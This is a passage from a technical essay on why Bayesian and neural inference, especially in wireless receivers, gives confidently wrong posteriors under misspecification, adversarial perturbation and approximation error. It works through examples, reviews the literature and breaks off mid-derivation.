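A confident error doesn't require a neural network. Suppose a transmitter chooses between $x=+1$ and $x=-1$ and sends $+1$. The receiver assumes Gaussian noise of variance $s^2=0.1$, and an attacker moves the received value to $y=-0.5$. The formula $L=2y/s^2$ gives an LLR of $-10$, so the receiver assigns $x=+1$ a probability of about 0.005%. This is the exact posterior for the receiver's model, which includes noise but no attacker.

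Under that model, $-0.5$ is an ordinary value for a transmitted $-1$, since it lies 1.6 standard deviations from $-1$ and 4.7 from $+1$. Moving a symbol from $+1$ to $-0.5$ takes 2.25 times the symbol's power, but an attacker with a PSR of $-10$ dB could do this to about 4% of the symbols if it left the rest unchanged.

### Adding a jammer to the model

Now let the model include a jammer who is active with probability $\rho$ and raises the noise variance to 1.1. Writing $N(y;x,v)$ for the Gaussian density with mean $x$ and variance $v$, the likelihood becomes

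$$p(y\mid x)=(1-\rho)\,N(y;x,0.1)+\rho\,N(y;x,1.1).$$

At $y=-0.5$, the density under ordinary noise is 0.000016 if the transmitted symbol is $+1$ and 0.36 if it is $-1$. Under jamming, the two densities are 0.14 and 0.34. For this same received value, the receiver gives the true symbol, $+1$, a posterior probability of about 0.4% if its prior probability of jamming, $\rho$, is 1%, and about 16% if $\rho$ is 50%.

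The decision stays wrong for every $\rho$. Both kinds of noise are symmetric and make small disturbances more likely than large ones, so the symbol nearer to the received value is always more probable. Even a receiver that is certain of jamming assigns the true symbol a probability of only 29%. The received value also raises the probability of jamming only from 1% to 1.3%, because a $-1$ sent without jamming explains it well.

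Describing the attack more accurately can correct the decision. Suppose the model instead includes an attacker who shifts the symbol by 1.5 toward the opposite value, in addition to the ordinary noise. The table shows the probability that each model assigns to the true symbol.

| Assumed attack | Prior of 1% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra noise, variance 1.1 | 0.4% | 16% |
| Shift of 1.5 toward the opposite symbol | 3.4% | 77% |

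If the model includes the attacker's shift and gives it a prior probability above about 22%, the receiver decides correctly. But the designer has to guess the attacker's method in advance, and an attacker who learns of the guess can stop attacking. The receiver would then misread some ordinary signals as attacked ones.

### Where the posterior goes as data accumulate

More data usually make this kind of error worse. For $n$ independent observations from a true distribution $p_0$, the log odds between two hypotheses $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the prior log odds plus a sum of $n$ terms. The average term approaches

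$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid\theta)}{p(y\mid\theta')}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_{\theta'})-\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

The odds therefore grow exponentially in favour of the hypothesis closer to $p_0$ in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose the transmitter repeats $+1$ and the attacker shifts every copy, so that the received values scatter around $-0.5$ with variance 0.1. The divergence from $p_0$ is 11.25 to the hypothesis $+1$ and 1.25 to $-1$, so each copy lowers the LLR by 10 on average. After ten copies, the posterior probability of $+1$, the symbol actually sent, is about $e^{-100}$.

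Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior concentrates on a set of hypotheses that depends on the model, the prior and the source of the data. The set can contain several points, and the posterior need not converge to a fixed distribution over them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters, where the posterior also concentrates near the points of smallest divergence.

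Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed that for models with finitely many parameters, under regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a narrowing normal distribution around the best-fitting parameter $\theta^*$, but generally with the wrong width. In their example, the mean is unknown and the model assumes a variance of 1. If the true variance is 4, a 95% interval contains the mean 67% of the time, however many observations there are. If the true variance is below 1, the interval is too wide. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, has since proved versions without the usual smoothness conditions for models with concave log-likelihoods.

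Coverage of $\theta^*$ is also of little use if the attacker has moved $\theta^*$ away from the truth. If the receiver estimates an unknown amplitude from the shifted copies above, its interval narrows around $-0.5$ as copies accumulate and excludes $+1$ more and more firmly. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that more data reduce the influence of a poorly chosen prior but generally don't remove the effect of a wrong likelihood.

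The hypothesis with the smallest divergence can still be badly wrong about the quantity that matters. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, consider a Gaussian model fitted to data from some other distribution. The fit recovers the true mean and standard deviation but can understate the probability of a six-standard-deviation event by a factor of 14 million. They call that case almost perversely extreme, since even a moderate sample would show that the data weren't Gaussian. The misfit would be harder to notice if the distribution looked Gaussian in the centre but had heavier tails.

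Kullback-Leibler divergence also gives outliers great influence, because $-\log p$ has no upper limit. Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, point out that a small fraction of outliers can dominate the fit for this reason. Under a Gaussian model, one observation ten standard deviations from the mean adds as much to the misfit as a hundred observations one standard deviation away. An attacker can therefore control the result by corrupting only a few values.

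Misspecification can make a posterior overconfident in some places but not others. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a reconstruction of seismic wave speeds from sensors whose assumed positions were wrong. The standard posterior was overconfident near the sensors, but in the central region it was less confident than an alternative posterior designed for prediction.

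The posterior can even fail to converge to the best single hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted regressions to data whose noise level varied, using models that assumed it was constant. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to worse and more complex models. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, connects such failures to the shape of the model class. A mixture of wrong distributions can be closer to the truth than any one of them, and the posterior may then approach the best mixture instead of the best single distribution.

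### Two equally wrong hypotheses

Suppose the attacker cancels the transmitted symbol, so that the receiver gets only noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The receiver considers two hypotheses, a mean of $+1$ and a mean of $-1$, both with the correct variance. Ideally, the posterior would be near 50%, because the hypotheses are equally far from the truth and the data contain no information about what the transmitter sent.

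The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) after $n$ observations is $2\sum_i y_i$, which has mean 0 and standard deviation $2\sqrt n$. An LLR of 4.6 in either direction puts one hypothesis above 99%, so random drift is enough to make the posterior confident.

| Observations | Datasets in which one hypothesis exceeds 99% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 100 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, found that when two models are equally wrong but make different predictions at their best-fitting parameters, the posterior becomes nearly certain of one of them given enough data, and it favors each in half of datasets. In one of their examples, the data are tosses of a fair coin and the hypotheses put the chance of heads at 40% and 60%. With 1,000 tosses, one or the other hypothesis has a posterior probability above 99% in about 73% of datasets.

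If one hypothesis is slightly less wrong than the other, the posterior eventually settles on it, but this can take a lot of data. When Yang and Zhu changed the first hypothesis from 40% to 42%, closer to the truth, the worse hypothesis still received a posterior probability above 99% in 14.8% of datasets with 1,000 tosses. The chance of this stayed above 1% for all sample sizes from 36 to 11,611.

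The behaviour is milder when the best-fitting versions of two models coincide. Suppose the true mean is 0 and the hypotheses are "negative" and "positive", with the size of the mean left free. If the assumed variance is correct, the posterior probability of "positive" is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across large datasets, so one hypothesis exceeds 99% in 2% of datasets. If the assumed variance is a ninth of the true one, the share rises to 44% by Yang and Zhu's formula. Neither hypothesis has any support, so these are confident errors, and overstating the precision of the data makes them far more common.

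Yang and Zhu took up the problem because evolutionary trees, which show how species split from common ancestors, often get suspiciously high posterior probabilities when biologists infer them from DNA. The first Bayesian analysis of this kind, in 1996, gave its tree of five great apes a probability of 0.9999 from 739 DNA positions. Different evolutionary models can also give conflicting trees from the same data, each with very high probability.

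Yang and Zhu simulated four species that split at a single point, which made the three candidate trees equally wrong. DNA positions changed at different rates, but the analysis assumed a single rate. One tree received a posterior probability above 99% in 8% of the shortest datasets and 97% of the longest. In a second simulation, one candidate was the true tree, but a very short branch separated its two splits. A wrong tree exceeded 99% in 3.8% of datasets with 1,000 positions, 16.6% with 10,000, 9.7% with 100,000 and none with a million. Collecting ten times as much data could therefore make a confident error more likely.

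Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another, so its output doesn't reveal when all of them fit badly. In the example with the cancelled symbol, adding the hypothesis of mean 0 would solve the problem. With 100 observations, that hypothesis would beat both others by a factor of more than $e^{30}$ in about 95% of datasets. Biologists have proposed the equivalent for evolutionary trees, which is to give positive prior probability to trees in which several species split at once. Yang and Zhu object that such trees may be biologically implausible, and that the posterior becomes extremely sensitive to the prior.

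### Counting the same evidence many times

A model can describe each observation correctly and still go wrong by treating them as independent. Suppose the transmitter repeats one symbol $n$ times, and each copy receives noise of variance 1. Half of that variance comes from a disturbance that is the same for all the copies, such as slow interference, and half is independent. With $\bar y$ for the average received value, the correct LLR and the one that assumes independence are

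$$L_{\text{correct}}=\frac{2\bar y}{0.5+0.5/n},\qquad L_{\text{independent}}=2n\bar y .$$

The two LLRs agree for a single symbol. As $n$ grows, the correct LLR levels off at $4\bar y$ because averaging can't remove the shared disturbance, while the other LLR grows in proportion to $n$.

| Copies | Error rate the receiver expects | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.08% | 9% |
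| 100 | about $10^{-23}$ | 8% |

The 100 copies contain about as much information as two independent ones. Both formulas give the same decisions and so the same accuracy, but the receiver that assumes independence is more than 99% confident almost every time and wrong in about one case in thirteen.

An attacker can exploit this by disturbing every copy in the same direction. With 100 copies of $+1$ and an assumed noise variance of 0.1, independent jamming noise of variance 1.21 averages out and leaves an LLR of around $+2000$. A constant shift of $-1.1$ uses the same power and produces an LLR of around $-200$.

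LDPC decoders also add LLRs as if their errors were independent. Corrupted pilots can spoil the channel estimate for many symbols at once, so the decoder counts one mistake as many separate pieces of evidence. This could help explain why the attack by Saini and colleagues concentrates on the pilots, although they didn't test this explanation.

Overcounting is probably not the main reason for extreme posteriors over evolutionary trees. Neighbouring DNA positions can influence each other's evolution, so a model that treats them as independent exaggerates the information they contain. Yang and Zhu note that this should matter most in protein-coding genes, because positions elsewhere have fewer functional constraints. But the posteriors are more extreme for non-coding DNA, which they take as a sign that comparing wrong models is the deeper problem.

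### Bayesian brittleness

Owhadi and colleagues studied what happens to Bayesian inference when the model is wrong by an arbitrarily small amount. They measured the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For most common models of continuous data, they proved that perturbed models within any positive distance can produce posterior estimates across the whole range that the prior allowed, which they call brittleness. This holds for any number of observations, provided that the measurements are precise enough.

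The proof alters a model with a parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1 so that the posterior favours values near 1. For every $\theta$ below 0.999, the altered model has a very narrow notch in its density around the observed data point. The notch hardly changes the distribution as a whole, but it makes the observed value nearly impossible unless $\theta$ is at least 0.999. In Owhadi and colleagues' example, the notch reduces the density by a factor of a billion and moves the posterior estimate from 0.5 to nearly 1.

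Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion. They drew four data points from a model with $\theta=0.30$ and obtained a posterior mean of 0.26. With notches at the four points, the posterior mean could exceed 0.99, even though the original model at $\theta=0.99$ gives four values this low a probability of about $10^{-38}$. They object that nobody could know where to place the notches before seeing the data, or would believe in them afterwards.

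Owhadi and colleagues reply that a sensitivity analysis always looks for the worst prior given the data, so the objection would rule out that whole approach to robustness. They also argue that learning itself requires some instability. If every candidate distribution gives the observed data the same probability, the posterior equals the prior and nothing can go wrong, but nothing can be learned either. They then allow these probabilities to range from $1/\alpha$ to $\alpha$ times a reference value. In an example where the largest possible prior estimate is 0.5, the largest posterior estimate becomes

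$$\frac{1}{1+1/\alpha^2},$$

which is 0.8 for $\alpha=2$ and 0.99 for $\alpha=10$.

The statistician Larry Wasserman still considered the challenge unanswered at the end of 2013 (*Wasserman on Wasserman*). Owhadi and Scovel themselves remark in *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) that the problem doesn't seem to be mainly due to Bayesian methods. Evans, in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, argues that real measurements have finite precision and that the paper's class of priors may be too large to be informative. Owhadi and colleagues agree that Bayesian inference is robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, but expect brittleness to return when a fine grid approximates a continuous quantity.

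Much of the disagreement is about how to measure a small change. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) compares models by their log-likelihoods at the observed data, averaged over the prior, and proves that a small enough change by this measure produces only a proportionately small change in the posterior. A notch that lowers the density a billionfold changes the log-likelihood by about 21, so it is a large change by this measure, however narrow the notch is. The bounds loosen as the posterior becomes more concentrated. Similarly, moving $y$ by 0.1 in the opening example changes the receiver's LLR by 0.2 if the noise variance is 1, and by 2 if it is 0.1.

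The replies make a good case that brittleness shouldn't worry someone analysing ordinary data, but they are less reassuring when there is an attacker. Wallstrom and Higdon rely on nobody being able to tune a model to data that don't exist yet, which doesn't stop an attacker with access to the model from tailoring the data to it. The Gaussian receiver has no notches to exploit, so the attacker needs power for every change in the LLR, but a learned posterior may have unintended weak spots.

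### Faulty inference or false premises

At $y=-0.5$, an LLR of $-10$ is correct for unattacked signals, since only about one in 22,000 of those with that value comes from a transmitted $+1$. A receiver that gave $+1$ a probability of 10% there would be badly miscalibrated on ordinary traffic. If an attacker has shifted a transmitted $+1$ to that value, the receiver is confidently wrong because its model falsely assumes that nobody interferes, but its inference from that model is correct. An LLR of $-30$ at the same $y$ would be an inference error, because the receiver's own model doesn't justify it.

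Engineers can distinguish computational error from model error by testing the receiver on data simulated from its own model. Exact inference is calibrated on such data by construction, so any miscalibration must come from the computation. If the receiver passes that test but fails on real signals, the model is wrong. *Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction* (Cohen, Park and colleagues, 2022) similarly notes that even exact Bayesian training of a network's weights guarantees calibration only if the model is well specified. It adds that communication systems easily violate this condition because devices often need simple models and have little data.

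A false prior is enough to break the guarantee. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows that if the true parameter is fixed and the prior is spread out, some false hypotheses will often receive high posterior probability. The false hypothesis can simply be that the parameter lies outside a tiny interval that actually contains it. Such an error needn't lead to a bad decision, unlike a wrong bit with an LLR of $-10$.

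Opinions differ on whether to blame a method for its user's wrong assumptions. Yang and Zhu argue that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is a bad property in any method. They acknowledge the view that extreme posteriors are a "user error", caused by leaving the true model out of the comparison, but reply that biologists have spent three decades improving their models. Jewson describes a defence of the posterior that doesn't require a true model. The exact posterior has the highest evidence lower bound of any distribution, and this bound balances fit to the data against distance from the prior. Anyone who accepts this trade-off can use the posterior under a wrong model, but the trade-off doesn't ensure that conclusions given 99% probability are correct 99% of the time. Power posteriors therefore change the trade-off by giving the data less weight.

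A receiver that models jamming at the correct frequency isn't calibrated either if the attacker behaves differently from the assumed noise. Suppose attacks affect 1% of symbols, as the receiver assumes. The receiver models them as extra noise of variance 1.1, but the attacker always shifts the symbol by 1.5 toward the opposite value. At $y=-0.5$ the receiver gives $+1$ a probability of 0.4%, while the true frequency of $+1$ is 3.4%, nearly nine times as high.

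This distinction determines whether more training can help a neural receiver. If the network returns an LLR of $-30$ at $y=-0.5$, more clean training data or a better architecture may bring it closer to $-10$. If it returns $-10$, it already matches the exact LLR under its training simulator, and further training on the same simulator will not correct the error.

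## Errors that variational and neural approximation add

The approximation errors that can push an LLR from −10 to −30 have several sources, and the remedy depends on the source. Some occur on ordinary data, and others only on inputs that the training data hardly covered.

### Approximations that are too narrow

Variational inference minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, the average of $\log(q/p)$ over the approximation $q$. This average becomes large if $q$ puts probability where the exact posterior $p$ has almost none, but increases much less if $q$ misses a region where $p$ is high. The best $q$ therefore tends to sit inside one region of high probability, so this direction of the divergence is called mode-seeking. NPE training minimises the mode-covering direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which averages over $p$ and penalises $q$ for missing anything likely.

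Suppose the exact posterior over two parameters is Gaussian, each parameter has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A factorised approximation treats the parameters as independent, with variances $v_1$ and $v_2$. If $\Sigma$ is the exact covariance matrix, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\tfrac12\sum_k\Big[v_k(\Sigma^{-1})_{kk}-\log v_k\Big]+\text{const},$$

which is smallest at

$$v_k=\frac{1}{(\Sigma^{-1})_{kk}}=1-0.9^2=0.19.$$

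This is the variance that one parameter would have if the other were known exactly. *Beyond prediction* (2015) derives the same formula for any number of parameters and shows that the variance is right only for a parameter that is uncorrelated with all the others.

With a variance of 0.19 instead of 1, a 95% interval contains the true value only 61% of the time. If the posterior mean is 1, the stated probability that the parameter is positive rises from 84% to 99%.

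Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ gives the correct variance of 1 for each parameter, but it ignores the correlation and so overstates the joint uncertainty. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024) proved in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* that when parameters are correlated, a factorised approximation can match at most one of three quantities: the variances, the diagonal of $\Sigma^{-1}$, or the determinant of $\Sigma$, which measures the overall spread.

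The same narrowing can affect a posterior over a network's weights. *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes the overconfidence of variational networks on unfamiliar inputs to this narrowing rather than to Bayesian inference itself.

### Certainty about one of two peaks

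If the posterior has two peaks, a mode-seeking approximation can turn an even split into near certainty. Suppose the exact posterior over two bits gives 50% to 00 and 50% to 11. If a factorised approximation gives any probability to 01 or 10, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is infinite. The only factorised approximations that avoid this put all their probability on 00 or all of it on 11, so variational inference returns one of those two. A network trained with the NPE loss and a separate output for each bit would instead give each bit a 50% chance of being 1. That wrongly implies a 25% chance each for 01 and 10, but it is not a confident error.

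*Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz, 2025) stud ​ies the continuous version. Its example is an equal mixture of two round Gaussians with variance 1, centred at $(-m,-m)$ and $(m,m)$. At $m=3$, the factorised approximation settled on one peak, and which one could depend on where the search started. The exact posterior gives a 50% probability that the first parameter is positive, while an approximation on the upper peak gives 99.9%.

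Covering both peaks would give a mode-seeking divergence of about 6.6, compared with $\log 2\approx0.69$ for a single peak. The divergence is larger because a $q$ with two peaks in each coordinate puts half of its probability near $(-3,3)$ and $(3,-3)$, where the exact posterior is almost zero.

The approximation doesn't always settle on the more probable peak. Sheng and colleagues show that, for well-separated peaks, settling on one gives a divergence of $a-\log w$, where $w$ is that peak's exact probability and $a$ is the divergence left after fitting it alone. A round Gaussian peak has $a=0$, and one with a correlation of 0.9 has $a=0.83$. If the posterior has one peak of each kind, the approximation therefore settles on the round one once its probability exceeds about 30%, even if the other is more probable.

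A richer family of approximations can help. In Sheng and colleagues' example, rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees puts both peaks on one axis, so a factorised approximation can represent them exactly. But Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024) found in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* that training can lose peaks even if the family can represent them all.

The mode-covering direction can instead put too much probability between the posterior's peaks. If an NPE network can output only a single Gaussian and the exact posterior has peaks at −3 and 3, the best fit has mean 0 and variance 10. This fit gives 25% probability to values between −1 and 1, while the exact posterior gives them about 2%. More flexible networks can represent both peaks.

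These errors occur on data simulated from the model itself, so they don't require an attacker or a shortage of training data. Restarting the search from several points may reveal a missing peak, and a long sampling run can provide a reference posterior. The neural receivers that Saini and colleagues attacked are unlikely to have this problem, because cross-entropy training is mode-covering.

### One network for every observation

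Even if the chosen family contains a good approximation, an amortised network may not find it. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separated these two errors. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which turns an image into an approximate posterior over a short hidden code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. If $q^*$ is the best member of the family for a particular image and $q$ is the encoder's output, the total error is

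$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{amortisation gap}}.$$

Cremer and colleagues measured the amortisation gap by optimising the approximation separately for each image and comparing the result with the encoder's output. They used images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and a simplified version of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The gaps are in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm.

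| Images | Family of posteriors | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Factorised Gaussian | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| MNIST | Flexible | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Factorised Gaussian | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Factorised Gaussian | 14.8 | 37.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flexible | 1.6 | 42.1 |

On the photographs, a more flexible variational family nearly removed the approximation gap but left a large amortisation gap. A larger encoder reduced the amortisation gap on Fashion-MNIST from 4.2 to 3.1 nats. All of these gaps were measured on training images, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the error.

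A large gap doesn't necessarily mean overconfidence, because the encoder's posterior can also be too wide. But in one example that Cremer and colleagues plotted, the encoder's posterior hardly overlapped the exact posterior, so the encoder gave high probability to the wrong codes.

### Inputs that the simulator almost never produces

The NPE loss averages the error over simulated data, so what the network returns for inputs that the simulator never produces does not affect the loss. This is the support argument, after the support of a distribution, which is the set of values it can produce. Gaussian noise can produce any received value, but the loss gives very rare values almost no weight.

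The receiver designed for symbols of $+1$ or $-1$ and a noise variance of 0.1 would, under those conditions, receive a value above 3 about once in 15 billion symbols. The exact LLR at $y=3$ is $+60$. If a network returned $-60$ for all such values, its average loss would rise by only about $4\times10^{-9}$, and a training set of a billion symbols would probably contain no example to correct the error.

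An attacker can produce rare inputs without making any single value look unusual. On the grid of 3,584 values that Saini and colleagues used, a perturbation at a PSR of −20 dB has length 6. Noise with a tenth of the signal's power has a length of about 19, but it is spread over all directions, so its component along any fixed direction has a standard deviation of only 0.22. Noise would match the perturbation only if its component in that direction were 27 standard deviations out. Unless a different message or channel moves the signal in the same way, the training data will contain practically nothing like the attacked input.

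Ordinary changes can have the same effect. For example, the training loss of the DeepRx model that Elnashar tested did not constrain its output for slots with three pilot symbols.

The argument doesn't cover every wrong model. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) points out that data from a faulty model can still look like ordinary simulated data. For example, an attacker may shift a $+1$ to −0.5, and the network has plenty of training examples near that value.

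One way to tell these cases apart is to train several networks on the same simulator from different random starting weights. If they agree on ordinary signals but disagree on attacked ones, training did not determine the output for the attacked signals. Agreement on attacked signals is weaker evidence that training did determine it, since similar networks may extrapolate in similar ways. Engineers can also add the rare inputs to the simulator and retrain, but they then have to specify how often each message leads to such an input, which means modelling the attacker.

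### Too few simulations

A network can also be overconfident on familiar inputs if it has trained on too few examples. Suppose a parameter is a weighted sum of 50 measured quantities plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. A simple NPE model estimates the 50 weights and the noise variance from 100 simulated pairs. The weights fit about half of the noise in those pairs, so the estimated noise variance is only about 0.5. On new data the model's prediction errors have a variance of about 2, because errors in the weights add to the noise. Its 95% intervals contain the parameter only about 67% of the time. With 10,000 pairs, coverage would be almost exactly 95%.

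In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested how common this is. They ran NPE and several related methods on seven problems, including queues, epidemics and gravitational waves, with 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For the amortised methods, they trained five networks at each simulation budget and measured coverage on at least 5,000 new simulations. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem.

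Overconfidence tended to be worse with small simulation budgets, but a large budget did not guarantee good coverage. It was also worse for methods that fit a single observation and choose new simulations in rounds. Hermans and colleagues suggest that an overconfident early round may exclude plausible parameters, so later rounds never simulate the data that would correct the mistake.

The experiment assumed a perfect simulator, so these failures come from the inference methods and not from a wrong model. *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025), a smaller application, gives similar evidence, since calibration improved when it used 30,000 training simulations instead of 3,000.

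Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, connect the NPE loss to coverage. If $D$ is the average divergence between the exact and learned posteriors over simulated data, then

$$|\text{actual coverage}-\text{stated coverage}|\le\sqrt{D/2}.$$

An average divergence of 0.02 nats therefore limits the coverage error to 10 percentage points. But $D$ refers to unlimited simulated data, while training minimises the loss on a finite sample, where the fit looks better than it is. Laplante and colleagues instead minimise the worst loss over all data distributions within a set distance of the sample, which gave wider posteriors and better coverage when simulations were scarce.

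How wide a posterior should be depends on its use. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) argues that perfect posteriors are unattainable and that scientists should above all avoid overconfident ones, because wrongly ruling out a hypothesis does more harm than failing to rule one out. The case for caution is weaker in decoding, because LLRs that are too small on correct bits make the wrong bits harder to correct.

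A shortage of simulations is fairly easy to recognise because the loss is clearly higher on new simulations than on the training set, and both this difference and the coverage error shrink as the training set grows. It is probably a minor problem for receivers trained on a simulator, which can easily generate new examples. It matters more when engineers fine-tune a receiver on a limited set of recordings from one site.

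### Confidence far from the data

A network's output outside its training data depends on its architecture. Many networks use the ReLU function, $\max(0,t)$, which makes the output piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into finitely many regions and the output in each is a linear function plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such classifiers become arbitrarily confident far from the origin in almost every direction.

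The proof multiplies an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and stays there. For a network that outputs an LLR, this means that

$$L(\alpha x)=\alpha\,v^{\top}x+c$$

for all large enough $\alpha$, where $v$ and $c$ are constants of that region. Unless $v^{\top}x$ happens to be zero, the LLR grows without limit. Dividing every LLR by a constant $T$, a common recalibration method, only means that the input has to be about $T$ times longer to reach the same confidence.

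Hein and colleagues checked this by scaling up images of random noise until the network assigned 99.9% confidence to some class. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range.

Growing confidence isn't necessarily an error, because with Gaussian noise the exact LLR of the simple receiver is $2y/s^2$, which also grows without limit. It becomes an error if large values of $y$ usually come from something else, such as a burst of interference.

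The theorem doesn't explain attacks that use small perturbations. At a PSR of −20 dB, the perturbation's norm is only a tenth of the signal's, which is too small to move the input far, and the theorem doesn't cover nearby inputs. Hein and colleagues call adversarial examples a related but different problem, and their experiments support the distinction. They trained some networks to give equal probability to all ten classes on noise images, and others to do so on the worst image they could find near each noise image. The table shows the average confidence in the most likely class for CIFAR-10.

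| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Training with worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial photographs | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

Training with noise removed the unjustified confidence on noise but not on adversarial photographs. Training with worst-case noise reduced confidence on adversarial photographs too, but not enough to identify them reliably. In a random pair of one clean and one adversarial photograph, the clean one had the higher confidence only 51% of the time, up from 3% under ordinary training.

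To test whether extrapolation caused a confident error, one can measure how far the input lies from the training data and check whether confidence keeps rising as one scales the input up. If the input is close to a correctly classified example, the network's local sensitivity is the more likely cause.

### Attacks on an encoder

VAEs offer an unusually direct way to separate an encoder's error from a change in the exact posterior. The decoder defines a likelihood $p(x\mid z)$ for an image $x$ and a code $z$. Its product with the prior $p(z)$ is proportional to the exact posterior, so a sampling method can approximate that posterior without relying on the encoder.

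In *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022) defend against an attacker who changes an image slightly to move the encoder's posterior as far as possible. They start from the resulting code and run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses gradients to move towards codes with higher posterior probability.

As the perturbation becomes vanishingly small, the divergence between the exact posteriors before and after the attack provably shrinks faster than the perturbation. A large jump in the encoder's output would then be mostly the encoder's error, which sampling could undo. The proof doesn't establish how small the perturbation has to be.

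In the experiments, sampling repaired much of the damage to reconstructed images. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, it raised the similarity between reconstructions of the original and attacked images from 0.36 to 0.76, where 1 means identical. Sampling helped less when a classifier used the codes. This table shows the classifier's accuracy without an attack and under an attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.1.

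| Task | No attack, encoder only | No attack, with sampling | Attack, encoder only | Attack, with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 90% | 76% | 8% | 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 78% | 56% | 0% | 14% |
| Digits in coloured MNIST | 100% | 42% | 4% | 16% |
| Colours in coloured MNIST | 100% | 100% | 6% | 68% |

Kuzina and colleagues say that their method doesn't reduce performance on clean inputs. On those inputs, reconstruction improved, but classification became less accurate in three of the four tasks. The classifier was trained on the encoder's average codes, so sampled codes may have been unfamiliar to it. Its low accuracy under attack therefore doesn't show that the exact posterior had moved.

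In most of these tests, the attacker didn't know about the sampling step. When Kuzina and colleagues included it in the attacker's objective, effective perturbations became much harder to find. But they used only projected gradient descent, and they acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks exist. Gradients through a long chain of sampling steps may be as uninformative as those through ten decoder iterations. If so, some of the apparent robustness would be gradient masking.

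Engineers could make a similar comparison for a neural receiver by computing the exact LLRs, or a close approximation to them, under the training simulator for the same attacked signal. Saini and colleagues report no such comparison, so it is unclear how much of their attack's success comes from the network's approximation.

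## How far a small change of input can move a learned posterior

A posterior depends on the data, so a change in a network's output under attack doesn't by itself mean that the network is faulty. To judge whether the change is excessive, we need to measure how far a small perturbation moves the posterior and compare that with how far it should move.

### A local measure of sensitivity

Let $q(\theta\mid y)$ be a network's posterior and $\delta$ a small change to its input. The divergence between the old and new posteriors is

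$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta\mid y)\,\|\,q(\theta\mid y+\delta)\big)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log q(\theta\mid y+\delta)-\log q(\theta\mid y)\big].$$

Write $g$ for the gradient of $\log q(\theta\mid y)$ with respect to $y$, and $H$ for its matrix of second derivatives. To second order, the difference inside the brackets is $\delta^{\top}g+\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$. The posterior integrates to 1 for every $y$, so the derivatives of that integral are zero. This makes the average of $g$ zero and the average of $H$ equal to $-\mathbb{E}_q[gg^{\top}]$, which leaves

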